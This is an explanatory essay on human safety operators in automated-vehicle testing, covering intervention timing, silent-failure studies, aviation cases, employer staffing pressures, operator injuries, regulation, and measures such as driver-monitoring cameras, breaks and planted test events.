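In an invented example, a car travelling at 45 mph is 5 seconds away from a stopped lorry when the lorry comes into view. Even firm braking has to start at least 1.5 seconds before the car would reach the lorry, which leaves 3.5 seconds to start braking. The car usually brakes when it is 3 seconds away, but sometimes waits until 2 seconds and still stops. An operator who waits until the car is later than it has ever been has half a second left. The average reaction time of 0.85 seconds from California's early reports would be too slow, even though this operator saw the lorry as soon as it appeared.

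The operator can act before being certain, but the more reliable the car is, the weaker the early evidence of a failure. Let p be the share of such approaches in which the car fails to brake. Let F be the share of its successful approaches in which it has started braking by a given moment. If it has not started by then, the chance that it has failed is

**p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − F))**

| Car fails to brake in | Later than 95% of normal braking | Later than 99% | Later than 99.9% |
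|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 approaches | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 approaches | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 approaches | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% |

If a car fails to brake in one of every 1,000 approaches, and has not yet braked at a point by which it would have in 99 percent of normal approaches, it will probably still brake. The operator should not wait for it to do so, because a collision is much worse than a needless stop. If a collision is 50 times worse, the operator should brake once the chance of failure passes about 2 percent, which means braking needlessly in about one normal approach in 20. An operator who never intervenes needlessly is probably waiting too long, and a company that orders its operators to hold back makes them wait longer.

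Drivers seem to wait before they intervene. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that people in a simulator responded to hazards later, and closer to a collision, when the automation was on than when they were driving themselves.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested how drivers respond to an unannounced failure, using a Swedish test track and 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked as test drivers or on automated driving. Each spent half an hour in a car that drove itself almost perfectly behind another car, at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). The car in front then swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, leaving the driver about three seconds to avoid it. The obstacle had been briefly visible from a bend more than ten seconds earlier.

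In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only brief instructions, and the car braked by itself two seconds before it would have hit the obstacle. Only one driver had started to steer by then, and another was asleep.

In the other two experiments the car did nothing, so the remaining 76 drivers had to act. They received reminders if they looked away too much. Sixteen had read in a manual that they had to supervise the car at all times. The other 60 were taught in a half-hour class that the car did not detect objects in the road and that the driver had to brake or steer around them.

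Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) hit the obstacle. The class made little difference. Of the 60 people who took it, 16 crashed, compared with 5 of the 16 who read the manual. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not help either. Among those who took the class, 9 of the 30 with this requirement crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 without it.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) examined video of the same 76 drivers. All but one kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of the drivers who crashed, none had braked, about half never steered, and a third did not have a hand on the wheel.

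Of the drivers who crashed, 95 percent said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. One had been about to steer but thought the car would avoid the bag. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car to handle the obstacle, 21 crashed, while none of the other 30 did. The typical low-trust driver started steering 1.9 seconds before reaching the obstacle, and the typical high-trust driver 1.1 seconds before.

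The link with trust may be weaker than it looks, because drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit a bag may explain the crash by saying they trusted the car. Most drivers who avoided the obstacle had also expected the car to act or been unsure whether it would. About 70 percent of those who crashed had paid relatively little attention to the road during the previous half hour, so waiting for the car to act was probably not their only problem.

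Some drivers also said that hitting the obstacle in a controlled test would probably not have been dangerous, and they might well have acted sooner for a real pedestrian. The 28 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often a professional test driver would fail. But the experiment is strong evidence that operators can fail to act even when a camera shows that their eyes are on the road.

### Other silent failures

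Pipkorn and colleagues reanalysed data from the same drivers, so their study is not an independent replication. Experiments with other silent failures have produced very different results, partly because some participants had much more reason to expect a failure.

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) reports the best performance. Twenty people supervised a simulated car at 18 mph on a bend, and in every trial its steering drifted off course, sometimes only slightly. They let the car leave the road in 0.25 percent of trials. They responded later when the drift was slower, by about 0.64 seconds for each extra second before the car would leave the lane.

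Mole and colleagues used a statistical model of these responses to predict the outcomes of other failures. If the drift left a driver 2 seconds to respond, the car would leave the lane in 1.3 percent of failures, or 4.4 percent if the driver was also doing a listening task. But when they added a one-second delay, roughly how much surprise slows a driver's response to an alert, the figure rose to more than 75 percent on typical British bends. The low failure rate therefore depends heavily on drivers expecting the failure.

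Wang and colleagues used more varied hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. Their 48 drivers had practised with one silent failure and could see the hazard, or a clue to it, for at least eight seconds. They still failed to take over in 32 of 218 cases (15 percent), and the average takeover came only 1.1 seconds before the collision. They did worse at night and when something hid the hazard at first. The research survey *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites a more extreme result, in which 75 percent of participants could not keep the car in its lane after the automation switched off without warning.

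People may respond sooner if they never stop steering. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 people overtook traffic in a simulator while the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. They responded faster when they and the automation steered together than when control passed from one to the other. The researchers detected responses differently in the two arrangements, which may explain part of the gap. A company testing a car meant to drive itself could hardly use shared steering, because the operator's corrections would hide the software's mistakes.

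### Air France flight 447

In these experiments people mostly failed by acting late or not at all, but the pilots of Air France flight 447 took over at once and did the wrong thing. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the accident in its final report of July 2012.

On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The autopilot was holding it level at 35,000 feet, and another automatic system was controlling the engines. The captain had left the cockpit a few minutes earlier, so two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected.

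The pilots knew immediately that they had to fly the aircraft, so this was not a silent failure. But the flight computers had also switched to a mode without their normal protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

| Time after autopilot disconnected | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Rolls right; stall warning sounds briefly twice; left speed display soon drops from about 275 to 60 knots | Pilot flying takes control and pulls the nose up |
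| 11 s | Climbing, eventually at up to 7,000 feet per minute | Other pilot says they have lost the speeds, then asks several times for a descent |
| 31 s | Left speed display is correct again | Pilot flying has lowered the nose, but the aircraft is still climbing |
| 46 s | Stall warning starts and continues for 54 seconds | Pilot flying selects full power and pulls the nose up again |
| 1 min 37 s | Falling at about 10,000 feet per minute; stall warning soon stops | Captain returns |
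| 4 min 23 s | Recording ends as the aircraft reaches the sea | |

Once the continuous stall warning began, the pilots had to lower the nose to recover. They never mentioned the warning. They may not have noticed it because another alarm had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds, or they may have doubted it because of the stall warning's earlier brief false start. A display was also showing guidance to climb slightly. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may have believed the aircraft was going too fast, since he later reduced power and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

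The warning stopped when the measured speeds became invalid, even though the aircraft was still deep in the stall. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning started again, so the right action appeared to make things worse.

Lack of time does not explain the first mistakes. The crew had 46 seconds before the continuous warning began and could still have recovered for some time afterwards, though by about two minutes recovery was doubtful. They had far longer than a test driver usually gets. All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous training season. The BEA listed "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path" among the causes, as quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

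### A crew that took over well

Eight months earlier, the crew of another A330, Qantas flight 72, also received a lot of bad information near Western Australia. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2011 final report, one of the three units that supply flight data began sending false values, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew received warnings both that the aircraft was stalling and that it was flying too fast. About two minutes later, the flight computers responded to the false data by pushing the nose down sharply.

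The captain, who was flying by hand, pulled back on the stick, and the aircraft recovered after losing 650 feet. It dived again less than three minutes later and lost 400 feet. The dives injured at least 119 people, but the crew landed safely. The investigators judged the crew's responses timely and appropriate.

Both crews disregarded stall warnings, so obeying alarms does not explain their different outcomes. The Qantas captain could see that the warnings contradicted each other, and he had steady standby instruments to fly by. He was also at the controls from the beginning, whereas the Air France captain returned to the cockpit when the aircraft was already falling, and his colleagues could not explain why.

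Perhaps the most important difference is that pulling up is the obvious response to a sudden dive, whereas the Air France pilots had to push the nose down while losing height. Two incidents can't show which difference mattered most, but they suggest that operators are more likely to act correctly when the remedy is obvious. It usually is when a driver has to brake for a pedestrian, but it may not be when a car has started to skid.

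### Skills that fade

Researchers have also tested Bainbridge's premise that skills fade without use. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even in pilots who said they rarely practised.

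The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising an instrument failure. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks. The researchers did not test the same pilots before and after years of automated flying, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. It does suggest that a company should test whether its operators can diagnose a failure, as well as whether they can steer and brake.

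In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system. They compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the system's introduction.

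The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Doctors may have found less for reasons other than AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, nearly doubled from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have found less because they were busier. Critics also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose skill within three months. The doctors may instead have searched less carefully because they had become used to having help, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

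Test drivers' ordinary driving skill is probably less at risk, because they often drive themselves to work. Skill loss is a greater concern for emergency manoeuvres, which few people practise, and for any operator who no longer does the underlying task at all.

### When intervening does harm

People also take over when they don't need to. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* Users described taking over because they expected a failure, but also because the car's driving frustrated or embarrassed them, or upset passengers or other drivers. The interviews can't show how many of these takeovers were necessary.

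Most needless interventions do no harm, but some cause a crash. In October 2018 a Waymo test driver in Mountain View, California, took control when another car moved into the lane ahead. The driver steered into the next lane without noticing a motorcyclist, who was hit and injured. Waymo, which had an interest in the result, said its simulations showed the software would have avoided the collision.

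The earlier formula for the rate of harm left this out. Adding it gives:

**rate of harm = (failures needing intervention × miss probability) + (needless interventions × chance that one causes harm)**

The invented fleet has 100 failures a year and a miss probability of 2 percent, which together produce two harmful events. If its operators also intervene needlessly 2,000 times a year, and one in 2,000 of these interventions causes harm, the total rises to three. If the company tells operators to step in earlier, the miss probability might fall to 1 percent while needless interventions double. The total would still be three, but needless interventions would cause two of the events instead of one.

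The balance also changes as the software improves. If the original fleet had only one failure a year but its operators still intervened needlessly 2,000 times, the operators would cause about as much harm as they prevented. If failures became rarer still and needless interventions did not, the test would be safer without the operators.

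## How companies staff, schedule and pressure their operators

An operator's employer influences how readily the operator intervenes. It also sets shift lengths, decides how many colleagues and supervisors the operator has, and tunes the car's brakes. The fifth condition requires the employer to make these choices so that operators keep watching, recognise failures, have time to act and act correctly. The employer often has commercial reasons to choose differently.

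### What an operator costs

At a hypothetical wage of $25 an hour, one operator in a car that runs 16 hours a day would cost $146,000 a year, and a second operator would double that. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has roughly 2,500 to 3,000 cars, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品*, 2026). Putting one operator in each of 2,500 cars for those hours would cost about $365 million a year, so a robotaxi business at that scale depends on removing the operator from the car.

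California regulations require a company to test its cars with a driver and then without one before deploying them commercially, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 test miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. At an average of 25 mph, ten cars driving ten hours a day would cover 50,000 miles in 20 days. Miles count equally whether the operator is bored or alert. The deployment rules also refer to a system that poses no "unreasonable risk", but they do not define the term.

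A company that wants to save money or reach a milestone sooner can weaken each of the other four conditions. Longer shifts and solo driving make it harder for operators to keep watching. Frequent software updates change how the car fails, so operators are slower to recognise new failures. Higher speeds leave less time to act. Operators hired in a hurry for a new city may have had little practice at emergency manoeuvres.

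Interventions also have drawbacks for the company. When an operator takes over, the engineers can't see what the car would have done next, and the software looks less mature. While California still required disengagement reports, a company could lower the number it reported by improving its software or by discouraging its operators from taking over.

Companies also have a strong reason to keep their operators performing well, since one death can end a testing programme, as it did for Uber in Arizona. But skimping on operators saves money long before it is likely to cause a crash. Suppose, using invented wage and crash rates, that a second operator adds $1 a mile in wages and reduces serious crashes from one every 2 million miles to one every 4 million. A fleet covering 84,000 miles a week, as Uber's did in late 2017, would spend about $1.1 million a quarter on second operators and prevent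 about one serious crash a year. Each crash prevented would cost about $4 million, which is cheap if a crash would close the programme. A manager whose bosses look at quarterly mileage and spending would usually see only the cost.

### Pressure to wait

Tesla's test drivers have described direct pressure not to intervene. In 2024 Business Insider interviewed nine of them about a programme called Project Rodeo. Those on its "critical intervention" team said Tesla trained them to wait as long as possible before taking over, according to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek. Tesla engineers defended the practice by saying that the company learns more when the car keeps driving itself.

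The cars ran red lights, crossed double yellow lines, ignored stop signs and broke speed limits on public roads, according to a summary of the drivers' accounts by the motoring site The Drive. When drivers took over because they felt uncomfortable, supervisors would tell them they had done so too soon. Even drivers outside the critical intervention team felt they had to let risky situations continue, or sometimes create them, to keep their jobs. John Bernal, a former test driver and data analyst, said nobody told him to break the law deliberately, but it was strongly implied. He said he was trained to wait "until the wheels touched the white line" before braking hard.

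If Bernal meant the stop line at a junction, that instruction made it impossible to stop in time. A car braking at 0.7 g from 25 mph needs about 9 metres to stop, even if the driver reacts instantly, which would usually carry it right across a pedestrian crossing.

These are the drivers' own accounts, and nine are too few to show how common the pressure was across Tesla's test fleet. The engineers' reason is valid, because an early takeover prevents them from seeing what the car would have done. Tests on a closed track or in simulation can provide some of the same information without endangering the public, but only for situations that someone has thought to stage.

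Telling operators that they took over too soon is harmful even when it is true. In the earlier example of a car that fails to brake in one of every 1,000 approaches, an operator who sensibly acted on a 2 percent chance of failure would take over needlessly about 50 times for each real failure. If a supervisor complained about each needless takeover, the operator would soon wait for more evidence before acting, and would start to miss real failures or respond too late.

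### One manager for 38 operators

Javier Medrano managed Tesla's test drivers in Houston until the company fired him on 1 May 2025. He is suing Tesla for wrongful termination in a 2026 federal case and has no lawyer, according to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing*.

Medrano alleges that his team grew from 15 to 38 operators, who worked three shifts around the clock, and that he was their only manager. He says Tesla's baseline was 15 operators per manager, a figure he attributes to Pete Scheutzow, the director of Tesla's Autopilot programme, according to Engadget's *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*. Other test cities had several safety leads, according to the complaint.

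The complaint also says that test drivers worked 60 to 80 hours a week on average and stayed on call at weekends. Spread over six days, that is 10 to 13 hours a day. Some of that time may not have been spent driving, but Uber allowed ten hours of driving a day before the Tempe crash and cut this to four afterwards.

Medrano's duties included checking video clips of the driving, riding along with operators every week and handling incidents. If 38 operators each drove for 60 hours a week, watching 1 percent of their driving would take 23 hours. With 15 operators, it would take 9 hours. But a lower ratio does not guarantee good oversight. Uber had about 16 operators per supervisor in Tempe, close to the baseline Medrano describes, and its supervisors rarely looked at the video they had.

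One of the Houston test cars crashed at 2:05 a.m. on 30 March 2025. Electrek reports that it hit a member of the public, but Engadget's account doesn't mention this. Medrano says he was so short of sleep that he handled the operator's call "while physically asleep" and gave her unsafe advice. She stayed at the scene for about an hour, where an allegedly impaired stranger approached her. Medrano's exhaustion can't have caused the crash, which happened before she called, but it matters because operators in trouble need competent help by phone.

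Medrano says he raised the staffing problem in February 2025 and received a performance ultimatum instead of help. When he told Scheutzow about the strain, Scheutzow allegedly replied, "I don't get the impression you're drowning." A human resources representative allegedly suggested that he set his phone to "Do Not Disturb."

After firing Medrano, Tesla promoted one of his subordinates into the job and brought in two more team leaders from Dallas, according to the complaint. If that is accurate, it is some of the best evidence that one manager had been too few, because it concerns what Tesla did, not how tired Medrano said he was.

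These claims are untested. Medrano has an interest in the outcome because he wants his job back, lost pay and damages. Tesla did not respond to Electrek's request for comment, and *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston*, in The Next Web, reports that the company has not commented publicly. The Next Web also reports that Medrano's operators belonged to the Rodeo team. If so, Tesla asked people who worked up to 80 hours a week to judge the last safe moment to take over.

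### Waymo's fatigue programme

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists a fatigue management programme for trained vehicle operators among the company's safety practices. With such a programme, a company doesn't have to rely on each operator to admit to being tired. Waymo also looks for risks in its operations before cars go onto public roads, using STPA, a method that traces how unsafe control actions could lead to an accident.

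The programme's existence shows that commercial pressure does not always prevail, but not that Waymo's operators stay alert. Better evidence of alertness would be a record of how often they became drowsy before and after the programme started, or of how many staged failures they missed late in a shift.

A fatigue programme also does little about boredom or phone use, and fatigue was not a factor in the Tempe crash.

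### Injuries from sudden braking

Operators can also get hurt when the car avoids a collision. In August 2026 TechCrunch reported on injury data from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator. According to Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, the data included at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025 to test drivers for Waymo and for Amazon's self-driving company Zoox. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) reports 16 injuries at Waymo's driving contractor and up to eight at Zoox.

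Most of the injuries happened when a car braked or swerved suddenly, and they included sprains, back pain and whiplash. Transdev, the contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025 (Mogg, 2026, *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*). That would leave about five for 2024. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports that injuries rose as the companies, Waymo in particular, expanded into new cities and drove more test miles. The increase therefore does not show that the cars became rougher.

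Some of the braking was unnecessary. Mogg describes a Phoenix driver who missed more than 150 days of work after the car braked for no known reason, and Zoox drivers whose cars stopped for road debris that did not exist. But braking can cause an injury even when it is the right decision. Richman reports that one Waymo test driver needed 175 days off after the car braked hard for children in its path.

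In another case, a Waymo car seemed to reverse without warning. The steering wheel spun, caught the driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack. Companies want operators to keep their hands close to the wheel so they can take over quickly, but this also exposes their hands to injury if the wheel moves suddenly.

Waymo told TechCrunch that safety was its main priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles it had driven with human operators. Zoox said it takes worker injuries seriously, that hard braking is sometimes necessary, and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles its test fleet had driven.

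Miles are a reasonable measure of risk to the public but a poor measure of risk to the operator. Suppose that Waymo's 16 injuries happened over 20 million miles, an invented figure. At an average of 25 mph, 20 million miles takes 800,000 hours, or about 400 years of full-time work. One operator in 25 would be injured each year, even though one injury every 1.25 million miles sounds negligible.

Contracting can make the problem harder to fix. Transdev can change its drivers' shifts, but Waymo controls the software that brakes the car. A driver who thinks the braking is dangerous may need Transdev to persuade Waymo to change it.

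After several harsh stops for debris that wasn't there, an operator may also start to override the brakes whenever the car slows abruptly. The operator would then sometimes cancel a necessary stop.

### Who bears the risk of a doubtful hazard

Developers can reduce needless braking by making the car wait for stronger evidence of a hazard, much as Uber did with action suppression, but this leaves more real emergencies to the operator.

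Zoox's cars have had the opposite problem, braking too hard, which has also hurt people outside the cars. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation after two Toyota Highlanders with Zoox's system braked suddenly and motorcyclists rear-ended them. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 to correct the braking, and NHTSA later closed the investigation after confirming that a software update had solved the problem, according to 凤凰网. Yet Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that the Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026. Both accounts could be true if the update fixed the fault NHTSA investigated but left other causes of hard braking.

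A hypothetical example shows the tradeoff a company makes when it changes how readily its car brakes. In a million miles, the car meets 100 real emergencies and 10,000 harmless objects that its software flags as doubtful. One in 50 needless hard stops injures the operator, and the operator misses one in ten emergencies in which the car does not brake.

| How readily the car brakes | Needless hard stops | Operator injuries | Emergencies left to the operator | Collisions |
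|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readily | 200 | 4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Moderately | 20 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Reluctantly | 2 | 0.04 | 20 | 2 |

Hitting a pedestrian is far worse than spraining an operator's neck. If a collision counts as 50 times worse than an operator's injury, the car that brakes readily does the least harm by a wide margin, though its operators then suffer most of the physical harm involved in protecting other people. The moderate setting looks best if injuries and collisions count equally.

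The reluctant setting looks even worse if the company also tells operators to delay taking over. If the delay made them miss one emergency in three instead of one in ten, the car would have nearly seven collisions per million miles instead of two.

A company can partly avoid this trade-off. Better sensors and software can reduce both needless stops and missed hazards. Driving more slowly gives the car more time to check an uncertain object and lets it brake more gently if the object is real.

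Mogg reports that a Zoox car stops suddenly when an internal fault shuts down its self-driving system, an event the company calls a "nogo." The car could hand control to the operator instead, but that would be safe only if the operator were ready to drive at that moment.

### Which rules are binding

Most published guidance on test operators is voluntary, but California's *Article 3.7* has legal force, and the California DMV can revoke a company's permit if it finds that testing poses an unreasonable risk. In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the DMV calls its 2026 regulations the most comprehensive in the country. But the rules apply only in California, and Medrano's operators were in Texas.

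SAE International publishes J3018, a guide to training test drivers and testing prototype automated vehicles on public roads. A company can follow it, or the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's advice, without any regulator checking that it does.

In Britain, the government's code of practice for automated vehicle trials is guidance, but ordinary road traffic law still applies to anyone who runs a trial. *PAS 1884* (2021), a guide from the national standards body BSI, gives more detail on how to select, train and test safety operators and provide refresher training. It also covers fitness to drive, and its training content includes safety protocols and the conditions in which the operator's vehicle can drive itself, according to the transport magazine CiTTi. In November 2025, BSI opened a consultation on an updated specification for trials that use a safety driver or operator, according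 to ISHN's *BSI Makes PAS 1881:2026 Update Draft Available for Public Consultation* (2025).

| Document | Status | What it covers on operators |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV testing rules | Binding in California | A test driver in the driver's seat who monitors constantly and can take over at once; training suited to the system's maturity |
| Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium guide | Voluntary | Hiring people who are not naively confident in the technology; briefings at least daily; periodic written tests |
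| SAE J3018 | Voluntary | Training test drivers and running road tests of prototypes |
| UK trialling code | Government guidance | A driver or operator who is ready and able to take control |
| BSI's PAS 1884 | Voluntary | Selection, fitness to drive, training, skills tests and refreshers |

It is easier to write rules for selection and training than for the pressures of the job. An inspector can ask for a training certificate, but the certificate won't show whether a supervisor has since told the operator to stop taking over so soon. Hours are easier to verify because vehicle logs record when a car was moving and who was in the seat, though regular checks of the video would be even better.

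## Measures meant to keep operators effective

Video checks identify an inattentive operator after the lapse has happened. Other measures work during the drive or prepare the operator for it. Studies of these measures have mostly recorded attention, sleepiness or responses to alerts, because serious crashes are too rare to compare. An experiment can therefore show that a measure improves these outcomes without showing whether it prevents crashes.

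### Cameras and alerts

A driver-monitoring camera estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointing. If the driver looks away from the road for too long, the car shows a warning, then adds sound or vibration, and may eventually slow down. This helps meet the first condition, that the operator is watching.

Some cars instead sense whether the driver is turning the wheel slightly, which is a much weaker check. For *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), four researchers from AAA, the American motoring organisation, simulated distraction on a California toll road by keeping their hands off the wheel and their eyes on a marker inside the car. Two of their cars had cameras and two sensed only steering. The camera systems warned the driver about 50 seconds sooner on average, in which time a car travels 1.4 kilometres at the test speed of 63 mph. When the researchers tried to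 fool the systems during ten-minute runs, they could stay disengaged for more than two minutes with the cameras and more than five with the steering sensors.

The researchers were acting, so the test measured how quickly a car detects inattention, not whether alerts make real drivers more attentive. A month-long study of Tesla drivers by Mueller and colleagues comes closer to measuring that. By the fourth week, the drivers took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended than they had in the first. Around the first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The harshest penalty, being locked out of Autopilot, may have worked better, since lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. But one driver accounted for most of them. These cars also monitored drivers by sensing steering, and people may adapt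 differently to a camera.

Two fatal crashes in 2024 exposed gaps in Ford's camera-based driver monitoring. The NTSB found that in each crash, a Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph. The system alerted drivers after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, but a glance at the road of just 0.2 seconds restarted the timer. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver glanced at the road three times for a total of one second, and the system classed him as attentive. It had alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, but he had gone back to looking at the central screen.

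In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver looking towards the windshield for the last five seconds before the crash. She was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another person in the same position, the system classed looking at the phone as looking at the road. The NTSB recommended that Ford count short glances away from the road that add up over time. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, already requires this for its top ratings.

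An employer can set stricter limits for its drivers than a carmaker would for customers, and it can have people check whether the camera system is right. Waymo's system can alert a test driver with a tone, a vibrating seat and a flashing light, and send live video to remote staff, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022).

Stricter limits also produce more alerts that drivers consider wrong. IIHS's *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (2025) reports a survey of 3,475 owners of cars with a monitoring camera. Of those who used the system, 97 percent had received at least one distraction alert in the previous 30 days, and drivers thought some were false. An operator who hears several false alerts a shift may start to dismiss every alert.

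A camera also can't tell whether someone who is looking at the road is thinking about it. In the Volvo test-track experiment, nearly all the drivers, including those who hit the obstacle, were looking at the road in the last two seconds. The method that Gerling Konrad and colleagues tested in Sydney does slightly better by checking whether the driver faces nearby pedestrians and vehicles. But it counted objects only up to 15 metres ahead, which a car at 45 mph covers in three quarters of a second. Even perfect eye tracking would not show that a driver has seen a pedestrian and is waiting for the car to brake.

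### A second operator

A second person can watch the road, the software or the driver. In AAA's tests, a colleague in the passenger seat watched the traffic and could end the run while the researcher at the wheel deliberately looked away.

Two operators miss a failure only if both of them miss it:

**pair's miss probability = first operator's miss probability × chance that the second also misses, given that the first has**

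Suppose each of two operators would miss one failure in ten when working alone. If their misses were unrelated, the pair would miss one in 100. But a pedestrian in dark clothing is hard for both of them to see, and both may be bored after the same quiet hour. If the second operator misses half of what the first misses, the pair misses one in 20. If each also relaxes because the other is there, and so misses one in five, while the second still misses half of what the first misses, the pair misses one in ten, the same as one operator working alone.

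Two studies suggest that adding a second person does not always reduce errors. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone in a flight simulation with an automated aid. When the aid failed to report a problem, the crews were as likely to miss it as the people working alone. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. The hospital required a second nurse to check most of the doses, but only about 1 percent of the required checks were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse told the second what to expect. The required checks were not clearly associated with fewer errors.

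A companion may help an operator stay awake. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (Cockram, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving-simulator experiment by Bier and colleagues in which having a co-driver delayed fatigue. This is an effect on alertness, and we can't infer from it how many failures a pair would catch.

The case for a second operator is therefore strongest when the two have different jobs. Uber's old two-person crews called out and checked hazards, so the colleague would soon notice if the driver went quiet. If both people only watch the road, they have no such signal, and each can assume the other is paying attention.

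### Breaks, rotation and short shifts

Breaks also help people keep watching. In Mackworth's experiment, a half-hour break fully restored accuracy. *Rest breaks and accident risk* (Tucker, Folkard and Macdonald, 2003) adds some evidence from injuries at a car factory where workers had a break after every two hours. The risk of injury rose steadily between breaks and was about twice as high in the last half-hour as in the first. The doubling is only a rough guide for test drivers, because factory work keeps people much busier than supervising a car does and the study did not assign workers to different schedules.

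Two hours at the wheel may be too long on a quiet route. Cockram and colleagues cite research in which people became sleepier and less vigilant after as little as 15 minutes of automated driving. Two operators in a car could easily swap seats every half-hour, although the one who leaves the wheel would be changing tasks more than resting.

Fixed breaks don't help someone who arrives tired. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (2022) proposes ways to prevent, monitor and mitigate fatigue during road tests. According to CleanTechnica, test drivers regularly fill in surveys about how tired they feel, and a supervisor can respond with a break, some exercise or different work for the day. Francesca Favaro, who led Waymo's safety research, told Axios (*Smart cars' biggest safety risk?*, 2022) that cameras can help but technology alone is not the solution. The surveys do little about complacency,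 and they depend on honest answers, which a company is more likely to get if tired drivers lose no pay.

### Planted test events

Because screeners miss more weapons when weapons are rare, many airports use threat image projection, software that occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener has to report the weapon and is then told it was a test, and the software records whether the screener caught it. This makes targets more common and lets the airport measure how many its screeners miss.

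Laboratory work suggests that immediate feedback matters. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets. Most failed, but short bursts of practice with common targets and immediate feedback worked. Afterwards, people kept a suitable criterion for reporting a target even when targets were rare again and they got no feedback.

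For a test fleet, measuring how often operators miss planted events could be as valuable as the practice those events provide. If 20 operators each drove four hours a day and faced one planted event an hour, together they would face 400 events in a five-day week. If they missed 20, the company could estimate their probability of missing such events at 5 percent, give or take about 2 points.

The difficulty is making the events both safe and realistic. A missed picture of a gun harms nobody, but a car that deliberately brakes late for a pedestrian could kill someone if the operator misses the test. Three designs avoid most of that danger:

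- The car sounds a takeover request when nothing is wrong. This tests the response to an alert, but tells the company nothing about silent failures.
- A staff member places a harmless object beside the road, and the operator presses a button on seeing it. This tests whether the operator is watching and can spot the object, though not whether he or she would notice the car making a mistake.
- The car makes a real but small error, such as a slight drift within an empty lane, and a separate system corrects it if the operator does not. This comes closest to a silent failure, but it is safe only if the separate system works.

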